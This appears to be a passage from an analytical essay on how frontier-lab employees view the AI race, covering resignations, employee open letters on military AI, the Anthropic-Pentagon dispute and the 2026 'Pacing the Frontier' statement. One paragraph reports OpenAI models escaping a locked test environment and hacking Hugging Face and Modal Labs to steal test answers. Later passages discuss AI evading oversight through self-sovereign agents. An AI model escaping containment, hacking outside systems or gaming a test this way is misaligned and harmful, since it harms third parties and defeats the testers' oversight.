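Some participants saw the idea of an intelligence explosion as a Silicon Valley preoccupation. A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Ahmed told UCLA DataX that people in China often say no when she asks whether they feel they are in an arms race with the United States. These are impressions from small numbers of conversations, but they are consistent with the Chinese planning documents.

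### What people said when they left OpenAI

Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Miles Brundage and Steven Adler all left OpenAI in 2024 and gave public reasons. Only Adler made the race to build AGI his main complaint.

Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He was criticizing priorities inside one company, and his criticism would make sense even if AI were an ordinary market with several winners. Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, posted that he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". This was a judgment about whom to trust with AGI, similar to the one Sutskever and Brockman had made about Musk in 2017.

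Brundage advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for AGI. When he left in October, after more than six years, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that the world wasn't either. Fortune (2024) reported that he also complained that OpenAI increasingly limited what he could say in published research. A company that believes a lead in AI could be decisive has a reason to restrict publication, but so does one worried about lawsuits or embarrassment, so his complaint is weak evidence of a winner-take-all belief among OpenAI's leaders. Futurism's *The world is also not ready* quotes him on his decision to influence AI "from outside the industry rather than inside". He later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to his Lawfare biography.

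Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI late the previous year, after four years there. He called an AGI race "a very risky gamble, with huge downside", said that no lab knew how to align AI, and argued that racing made it less likely that anyone would find out in time. He thought the labs were stuck in a "really bad equilibrium" because even if one lab wanted to be responsible, others could cut corners to catch up, which "pushes all to speed up".

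This is close to the predicament in the worked example. Adler agreed with the advocates of racing that the race was real and that one lab's restraint wouldn't end it, but he concluded that the labs should be candid about the regulation needed to stop it. An engineer who shares the advocates' view of the race can therefore end up wanting rules for everyone.

DeepSeek's new model alarmed investors on the day Adler posted. Altman said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. This is an example of one company speeding up in response to another, although releasing a product sooner does not have to mean testing it less.

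Resignation statements are an unusually biased sample. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose a large sum. OpenAI released former employees from the restriction after it became public, so Brundage and Adler could speak more freely. Among earlier leavers, we hear mostly from people who were willing to risk a lot of money. We can't distinguish someone who left over the pace of development but signed the agreement from someone who left for a better job.

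Resignation statements also depend on memory. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders "for quite some time" before reaching a breaking point. That may be right, but people who have just broken with an employer tend to remember old disagreements as steps towards the break. Messages written at the time would be better evidence, as they were for OpenAI's founders. Outsiders can also guess wrongly why someone left. In an online discussion about quitting labs in protest, a former OpenAI employee wrote that they wished the company had better security but hadn't left for that reason.

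### The argument for staying

Many people who share these fears keep working at the labs. In the introduction to an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Qureshi (2026) describes AI researchers who build the technology even though they expect mass job losses and some of them think it might kill everyone. Sun attends their parties and conferences and interviews them off the record. Speaking off the record probably makes them more candid, but readers can't check what they said or count how many said it.

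The argument for staying is roughly that somebody will build AGI whether or not any one researcher takes part. The leading labs will decide how it is built, and they also influence regulators and competitors. If worried researchers leave, less worried people will take their jobs. A worried researcher should therefore work at a careful lab and help it stay near the front. OpenAI made a version of this argument about itself as a company in its Charter.

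The argument's strength depends partly on whether a researcher can change what a lab does. The history of the Superalignment team is discouraging. Two of OpenAI's most prominent researchers led it, yet Fortune reported that it never got the computing power OpenAI had promised, and OpenAI dissolved it when they left. A defender can reply that this was one team at one company, and that a researcher has more influence where the leaders already agree about the danger. The lab researcher who praised the open discussion of risks seemed to work at a place like that, though allowing open discussion is much easier for a company than delaying a product.

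Adler's equilibrium is a harder problem for people who stay, because it applies even to a lab where everyone is careful. A careful lab near the front is still another fast competitor and may make the others hurry. If the others would have gone just as fast without it, the lab does little harm and may do a lot of good. If its presence shortens everyone's schedule by six months, its safety work has to be worth more than those six months. None of the people quoted here estimates how much a careful lab speeds up the others.

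The argument for staying is also financially convenient for alignment researchers, though that doesn't make it wrong. Ahmed told Overthink that a person might make $400,000 a year at Anthropic while telling themselves they were working on the problem.

People who leave a lab do not necessarily reject the argument. Leike soon joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded his own lab, so both still seem to have thought that a careful lab could do some good. According to Fortune (2024), Leike told remaining OpenAI staff that he believed they could bring about the cultural change the company needed, and added, "I am counting on you". Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reported that Brundage urged staff to raise concerns internally and warned that OpenAI would make bad decisions "if we succumb to groupthink".

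### What departures do to those who remain

In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of powerful AI had left. He had already quit and was a critic of the company, and his estimate doesn't show how many new people OpenAI had hired for the same work.

Losses like these could change a company without much changing its average opinion. Suppose that 30 of a company's 1,000 employees work on long-term risk and 14 of them leave. The share of staff working on long-term risk would fall from 3% to 1.6%, which a company-wide survey would probably miss. But some meetings would no longer include anyone whose job was to argue for delay. The effect would be larger if the company then closed the team.

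Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes this as a recurring pattern at technology companies. Executives support an idealistic team for a while, then lose interest as commercial pressures grow. Some of its members speak out, and the company closes the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer gives examples from Meta and Google as well as OpenAI. When Brundage left, OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team and moved its members elsewhere in the company, which could in principle spread their concerns. Ahmed and colleagues think the safety community gains influence this way, by having members scattered across many organisations.

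At least one of Brundage's colleagues also left, a policy researcher who had been at OpenAI for almost three and a half years. In a farewell message on the company's internal Slack, they cited Brundage's departure and the end of the team, and said they could now pursue safe AGI more effectively elsewhere. One person's exit can make the next person's more likely, which speeds up selection among those who remain.

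People who leave can still influence those who stay. Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. By the summer of 2025 it was well enough known that Field and colleagues included it in their interview questions. They don't report how many participants had read it, or whether it changed anyone's view of racing.

In their interviews, the seven current lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while the four former ones had mixed views. Doubters may be more likely to leave, or people may grow more confident among confident colleagues and less so after leaving. The former staff may also not have seen the latest models. The interviewers met the four only after they had left, so there is no record from these interviews of what those researchers believed while at the labs.

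## Employee letters on military work and the right to warn

Current employees have more to lose by criticising their company than former ones, and when they disagree in public they often do so as a group. Between 2018 and early 2026, tech workers wrote open letters about military contracts, secrecy and the rush to deploy AI. These letters are among the few dated records of where staff disagreed with their employers, and of whether they argued about the AI race at all. In a July 2026 statement, lab staff asked the whole industry to slow down, which the signers of the earlier letters had not done.

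### Project Maven

In March 2018 news broke that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Global News reported that Google said its technology was for "non-offensive uses only". In April, staff wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) gives a higher count.

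The signers argued from conscience and from Google's reputation. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," they wrote, as quoted in Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. They added that the contract put users' trust at risk, in the closing part of the letter, reprinted by South Asia Citizens Wire (2018). They neither accepted nor disputed a race with China. It was irrelevant to their position that Google should never build weapons, whether or not China was building them.

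Google gave way in June, when it announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the principles ruled out projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. Kelleher also wrote that dozens of workers had resigned in protest, while Software Ethics Casebook, citing Gizmodo, puts the number at about a dozen. In October Google dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

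Some of the organisers doubted that the victory would last. In August 2018 staff learned that Google was secretly building a censored search engine for China, and they wrote another letter. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes two anonymous employees who called fighting one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Their doubts proved reasonable in February 2025, when Google reversed its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance.

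### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees asked AI companies to let staff speak about risks. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the companies held a great deal of private information about the dangers of their systems and had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They wanted four commitments:

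1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no loss of equity for making it.
2. An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. A culture in which staff can also raise concerns with the public.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter does not mention a race, but when it came out, Kokotajlo, one of its 13 signers, told The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT* (Barrabi, 2024) quotes his complaint that OpenAI and others had adopted a "move fast and break things" approach. The letter was narrower than these criticisms, and someone with a winner-take-all belief could have signed it too. It allowed companies to protect their trade secrets, so an engineer could support reporting dangers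 to regulators and still want algorithms hidden from rivals.

Eleven of the letter's 13 signers had worked at OpenAI or still did, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, all of them from OpenAI, including all four who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signer who gave his name while working at a frontier lab. This pattern is good evidence that OpenAI staff thought signing was risky, even though OpenAI had stopped using its non-disparagement agreements the month before.

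The same timing makes it hard to credit the letter with any change at OpenAI. Platformer complained that the signers gave few details of the recklessness they described. That criticism is fair, but people asking for permission to disclose details could be expected to leave them out.

### The Amazon letter

In late 2025, Amazon employees warned in an open letter that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage" to democracy, jobs and the earth (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI*). They complained that tech leaders were speeding up a race to build the most powerful AI first, and they denied that any of this was inevitable. They demanded clean power for data centres, a say for ordinary staff over AI and AI-related layoffs, and no AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

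The signers questioned whether the race was worth the harm it would do. They did not discuss whether the winner would gain a lasting advantage, so someone could agree with all their complaints and still believe that it would. They listed job titles instead of names, ranging from principal engineers and applied scientists to warehouse workers, delivery drivers and a barista. Most of them did not build frontier models, so the letter is better evidence of how AI looks to people who have to work with it than of opinion inside a lab. It has had no known result comparable to Google's withdrawal from Maven.

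### Anthropic's two refusals

The next large letter grew out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

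Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a principled reason for refusing mass surveillance and a mainly practical one for refusing autonomous weapons. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and he argued that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to stay within the law offered too little protection. He wrote that today's models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to help improve them. Better models could therefore remove much of his objection to these weapons.

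Amodei fully accepted the contest with China. He wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat autocratic adversaries. He also said Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. So seeing AI as a national-security matter did not determine how far he would cooperate with the Pentagon, even when refusing was expensive.

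The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers who might endanger military systems. It also threatened to force the company to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. On 27 February 2026 Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Hegseth wrote that soldiers would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

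Hegseth also ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, but the formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interpreted the letter as applying the designation only to the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts. He also wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the department than it had differences.

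Anthropic sued in two courts over its designation as a supply chain risk, and the courts ruled differently. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model.

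In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different law. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to block uses the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse thought the court probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

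### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, it was asking Google and OpenAI to accept the terms Anthropic had refused. Staff at both companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

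The open letter had more than 200 signatures on 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* soon reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, with about half the signers giving their names. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at nearly a thousand. The organisers came from outside the companies and verified that each signer worked at one of them.

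The signers saw the negotiation as a coordination problem. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," they wrote, adding that this works only if nobody knows where the others stand. They published their signatures to make that known. The problem resembles the earlier worked example, except that the prize here was a military contract. But a pact between Google and OpenAI could not stop a third company from taking the job, and xAI had agreed to classified work that same week.

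The central demand was compatible with believing in a race against China, and some staff cited the race in Anthropic's defense. In March, 37 Google and OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, as Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reported. One was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The employees argued that punishing a leading American lab would harm the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness", according to Fortune (2026). Because a brief is written to persuade a judge, this may not have been their main reason for supporting Anthropic.

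Still, the signers were helping a competitor. Someone who believed that one AI company would soon take the whole market should have been pleased to see the government cripple a rival. The signers may have feared that their own employer would be next, or they may have cared more about the principle. Either way, their behaviour fits poorly with a strong commercial version of the winner-take-all belief but is consistent with the national version.

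The companies did not keep a common position on military use. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. That same day, OpenAI and the Pentagon announced a deal that OpenAI later called confusing, according to Amodei. The Decoder reported that more than 100 AI employees at Google had written separately to Dean asking for the same two limits. Google later allowed the military to use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Fortune (2026).

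Before that deal was final, more than 600 Google employees tried to stop it by urging Google to refuse all classified work. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported in April that they objected because secrecy would prevent them from knowing how the military used their technology. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). In May, union members at Google DeepMind voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition, and their union said they wanted to end all use of Google's AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military. Fortune (2026), which reported the vote, listed OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that had signed similar deals.

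### Why the demand narrowed

In 2018 Google staff opposed taking part in war at all, but in February 2026 they defended two limits on how the military could use AI. Eight years of talk about China may have persuaded them that military work was necessary.

That may be true of some. But organisers who wanted as many names as possible had good reason to ask only for the two limits, even if opinion had not moved since 2018. Both pacifists and hawks can sign a letter against mass surveillance, while the Maven letter was one that only people who reject all weapons work could comfortably sign. The two limits were also already the subject of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. And the April letter and the DeepMind union's campaign show that many Google staff still wanted much more.

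The Next Web reported that since Maven, Google had removed the language about weapons from its principles, won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and supplied Gemini to 3 million defence personnel. By 2026, the request staff made in 2018 would have required Google to give up a whole line of business rather than a pilot project.

The workforce changed too. Pulse's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI* puts the headcount of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at 70,000 at the time of Maven. By 2025 it was nearly 200,000. Even if nobody had left, about two-thirds of the 2026 staff would have joined after the Maven letter. Some of the letter's strongest supporters resigned, and people who objected to defence work could avoid applying once Google resumed such work. This selection could have made the workforce more tolerant of military work. AI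 professionals were asked about defence work directly in a 2020 survey, which measures their attitudes better than counting letters does.

The changes at Google and the terms of the dispute explain most of the difference between the letters. The legal threats made refusal riskier, which helps explain why companies signed, but they don't explain the narrower demand. The Pentagon was punishing Anthropic over exactly those two limits, so staff who mainly feared the government would have chosen something else to defend. National-security framing probably made it easier for staff to accept some military work, but nobody asked the signers whether it did.

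### When staff have leverage

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, argued that AI activism had early successes because AI specialists were scarce and shared a culture that helped them act together. He quoted Demis Hassabis, who said in 2019 that researchers "individually have a lot of power" because there were too few to go around. It also helped that companies like Google sell to the public, which makes them more sensitive to bad publicity than a contractor like Palantir. Few tech workers belonged to unions, though, and non-disclosure agreements kept many of them quiet.

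Workers' threats to leave were believable. Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16% of AI workers had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers overall. But he warned that universities were training many more specialists, and that newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might be less united. Both warnings look sensible in hindsight, although top researchers were still scarce enough in 2025 that Meta paid very large sums to recruit them.

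Belfield also described military AI as a game in which employees, managers and the government can each veto a change. In 2018 most prominent AI groups did no weapons research, and employees could keep it that way by refusing to cooperate. But a veto only protects existing arrangements. Once Google had resumed military work, staff who opposed it had to persuade managers to stop, which is harder.

The model also treats managers as a single player. In 2026, even a refusal by Anthropic's chief executive did not stop the Pentagon from going to another company. Staff would now need a veto at every capable lab to block military AI. "We Will Not Be Divided" was an attempt to build that power at two labs.

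### What signatures can show

The letters differ enormously in the share of the workforce that signed them.

| Letter | Signers | Workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, April 2018 | over 4,000 | 70,000 | 5.7% |
| Amazon, late 2025 | 1,235 | 1.53 million | 0.08% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google staff among the first 450 | almost 400 | nearly 200,000 | 0.2% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", OpenAI staff among the first 450 | more than 50 | under 10,000 | over 0.5% |
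| Google classified work, April 2026 | over 600 | nearly 200,000 | 0.3% |

The share of staff who signed the Maven letter was about 19 times the share who signed Google's April 2026 letter. These figures can't establish whether opposition to military work fell that far, because the number of signatures depends on both how many employees agree with a letter and how many of those are willing to sign it. If 6,000 employees at a company of 10,000 agree with a letter and 5% of them sign, it gets 300 signatures. At another company of the same size, a letter that only 500 employees agree with also gets 300 signatures if 60% of them sign.

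A count of verified signatures therefore gives only a minimum for how many employees agreed with a letter. At least 600 people at Google were prepared to oppose classified work in April 2026, and more than 20 of them were senior enough to have a good deal to lose. The count is almost no evidence of what the other 199,400 thought. Some will have disagreed, and others may have been afraid, never seen the letter or thought letters useless. An OpenAI employee who read Altman's message about red lines in February might have agreed with "We Will Not Be Divided" but not signed it, believing that the company had already accepted it.

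Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. OpenAI staff signed at more than twice the rate of Google staff, but this may not mean that they felt more strongly, because many Alphabet employees have nothing to do with AI. The gap might shrink or reverse if the comparison were with Google DeepMind alone.

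## The 2026 employee statement on pacing frontier AI

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They added that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to control the pace of development across the whole frontier.

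The signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC11, blurred this distinction. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause". Someone could sign whether they wanted AI to slow down that week or doubted that it would ever need to.

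### The summer of 2026

Anthropic had already made a similar request on 4 June, when it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

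On 21 July, a week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed a serious security incident. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had been taking a cybersecurity test in a locked environment. They found a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. Axios reported that they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing.

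The incident alarmed people at the labs and probably made the statement easier to sign, but it is less clear that it was the main reason people signed. Of the 70 signers who left public comments on the first day, only one, a data engineer at Meta, named the incident, calling it "a clear and undeniable warning sign". Many of the others wrote about AI taking over research, which had worried Anthropic before the incident.

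Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, though OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". Staff at the two companies who signed it were therefore agreeing with their employers, whereas staff who signed the earlier letters about military work were trying to change their employers' minds.

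Both companies also had a commercial reason to want agreed rules. Nolan describes two months in which the Trump administration restricted new models with little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company in that position might prefer a predictable pacing system even if it didn't fear its own technology.

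### Who signed

The organisers had collected most of the signatures before publishing the statement. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the day of publication. The count was 1,224 a day later, when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it, 1,273 on 30 July in Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The statement therefore gained only 190 signatures during five days of worldwide news coverage.

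akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a GitHub user's copy of the first day's list, gives the signers' employers. Andrew Trask compared the numbers that evening with the companies' headcounts on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the results. Trask's counts are slightly higher because people were still signing.

| Employer | Signers in the copied list | Share of list | Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
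|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | | | |
| Others | 18 | 2% | | | |

The Google figure is misleading because it divides signers from Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions by a headcount of about 10,000. That headcount can only be for DeepMind, since the parent company employs nearly 200,000 people. The share must be below 1.9% at DeepMind, and it is about 0.1% for the whole company. About three times as many Google employees had signed the April letter against classified military work.

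The share of employees who signed was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Anthropic hires many people who already worry about AI, which would produce such a difference. But Amodei and four of his co-founders also signed, so employees there may have felt more pressure to sign than to abstain.

The signers include unusually senior people, among them the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models. These people decide how fast their companies' research goes. By 2 August Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence had also signed. Neither Altman nor Hassabis was among the named signers on the first day, and Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Recruiters, salespeople, a lawyer and a content producer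 also signed, so the shares in the table are not shares of researchers.

On the first day, 267 signers (24%) withheld their names, compared with about half the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" and about half the signers of the 2024 letter on the right to warn. The most likely explanation is that signing had become safe, at least for employees whose boss had also signed.

In October 2025, campaigners published a statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence, which almost nobody from the labs signed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six signers from Anthropic's staff, four from OpenAI's and five from Google DeepMind's, with no corporate leaders among them. Nine months later, nearly 90 times as many people at Anthropic signed *Pacing the Frontier*. AI had advanced a great deal in between, and opinion may have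 shifted a great deal as a result. But the second statement also asked for much less, had the companies' approval, and came from organisers who had worked to recruit lab staff. The signatures don't show how much each of these factors mattered.

### The signers' reasons

Eighteen of the 70 comments in akrolsmir's copy mention a race or competition, almost always as an obstacle to caution, and a few more imply one. Some of these commenters were thinking of companies and others of countries. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, felt that competition forced every lab to keep its work on catastrophic risks to a minimum. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that the bigger threat was an arms race with China. He compared that race to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists went ahead with a test despite the fear that it might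 ignite the atmosphere.

None of the 70 asked for a unilateral slowdown. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to stay ahead and avoid "slowing development while competitors continue to advance". Even Swante Scholz of Google, who worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", did not ask the company to stop.

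Many signers were reacting to changes in their own jobs. Joseph wrote that models did more of his team's work every month, including designing experiments. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, had stopped writing code and now gave Claude high-level instructions. An anonymous colleague was terrified that outsiders still thought talk of AI's capabilities was marketing, while people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond their control "in two years or four". Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but said "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

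The employees disagreed about what to do. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, feared every future he could foresee without a negotiated slowdown soon. Micah Carroll, who works on the company's preparations for misaligned AI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary, but she thought it would be impossible to devise safely during a crisis. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted a larger share of research to go to safety, without reducing the total.

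So the 1,134 signatures are not 1,134 votes for slowing down. What the signers share is a belief that slowing down should be possible.

### Does this fit the prediction?

According to the worked example at the start, people who think second place is worth little will oppose slowing alone but can support slowing together. The position of Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, closely matches this prediction. He wrote that the world is in a "deadly race", that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and that everyone must therefore coordinate to slow down.

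Believing in a race is only part of a winner-take-all belief. Gao didn't say that the first developer would keep the prize, and hardly any of the other commenters said what a winner would gain. Carroll feared that "no nation will win, and we will all lose together", which is close to Tegmark's view that finishing first is worthless. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines did worry about one actor owning the future, but he thought a badly designed slowdown could cause this by centralising control of AI. Most of these people feel trapped by their competitors, and may or may not think that the winner takes all.

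The statement's wording also limits what we can learn from the signatures. The organisers wrote into the text that companies are under pressure not to slow down alone, so everyone who signed accepted that claim, including any who would have preferred their own company to stop. Employees who own shares in their company also have a financial reason to prefer a coordinated slowdown to a unilateral one.

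The largest gap is that nobody recorded the beliefs of those who didn't sign, who were about 90% of the staff at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Suppose 500 people sign at a lab of 5,000, and 200 of them hold a winner-take-all belief. If the lab has 400 believers, half of the believers signed, compared with 7% of everyone else. If it has 4,000, only 5% of the believers signed, compared with 30% of everyone else. Believers would be more likely than their colleagues to support pacing in the first case and less likely in the second, but the list of names would be identical. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore shows that people who see AI as a race can support slowing together, but not whether winner-take-all beliefs make that support more or less likely.

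### Common knowledge and conditional pledges

Some signers thought the list of names was itself useful. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, said that coordination becomes possible once people at every lab, in China as well as the United States, can see that the others also want to slow down. "We Will Not Be Divided" had published names for the same reason.

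Signing the statement doesn't commit anyone to anything, however. Researchers could instead make a conditional pledge, in which each promises to stop a certain kind of work once enough researchers at rival labs have promised the same. For example, a pledge might take effect only when 60% of research staff at each of the three largest labs had signed. Someone with a winner-take-all belief could sign early at little risk, because the pledge wouldn't affect their own lab until it also bound staff at the other two.

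Such a pledge would not affect labs outside the agreement, and an engineer who believes the race is winner-take-all might refuse to sign for that reason. It would also need a way to check that the signers had stopped, and their employers might replace them. But it would be much better evidence than a petition, because the signers would have agreed to give something up.

### From "An Alien Mind" to Amodei's plan

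In September several signers went further than the statement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September (Pachocki, 2026). He expected progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly build their own successors. He doubted that any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer, and found racing ahead at all costs "absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

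OpenAI was speeding up at the same time. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's estimate that AI agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers worked.

Unlike the signers who left comments in July, Pachocki also promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", though he wrote that broader interventions were required. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, understood these to include international coordination to enforce formal safety standards. The promise shows that a lab's chief scientist can think slowing down alone is worthwhile in some circumstances. But "as needed" lets OpenAI decide which circumstances qualify, much as its 2018 Charter did.

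Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published a more speculative essay at about the same time. He described "self-sovereign" AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks until they resemble "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies". Such agents would not work for the lab that built them, so the lab would gain nothing by building them first. If Ball is right that this could happen, even a purely selfish developer has a reason to care how fast its rivals develop AI.

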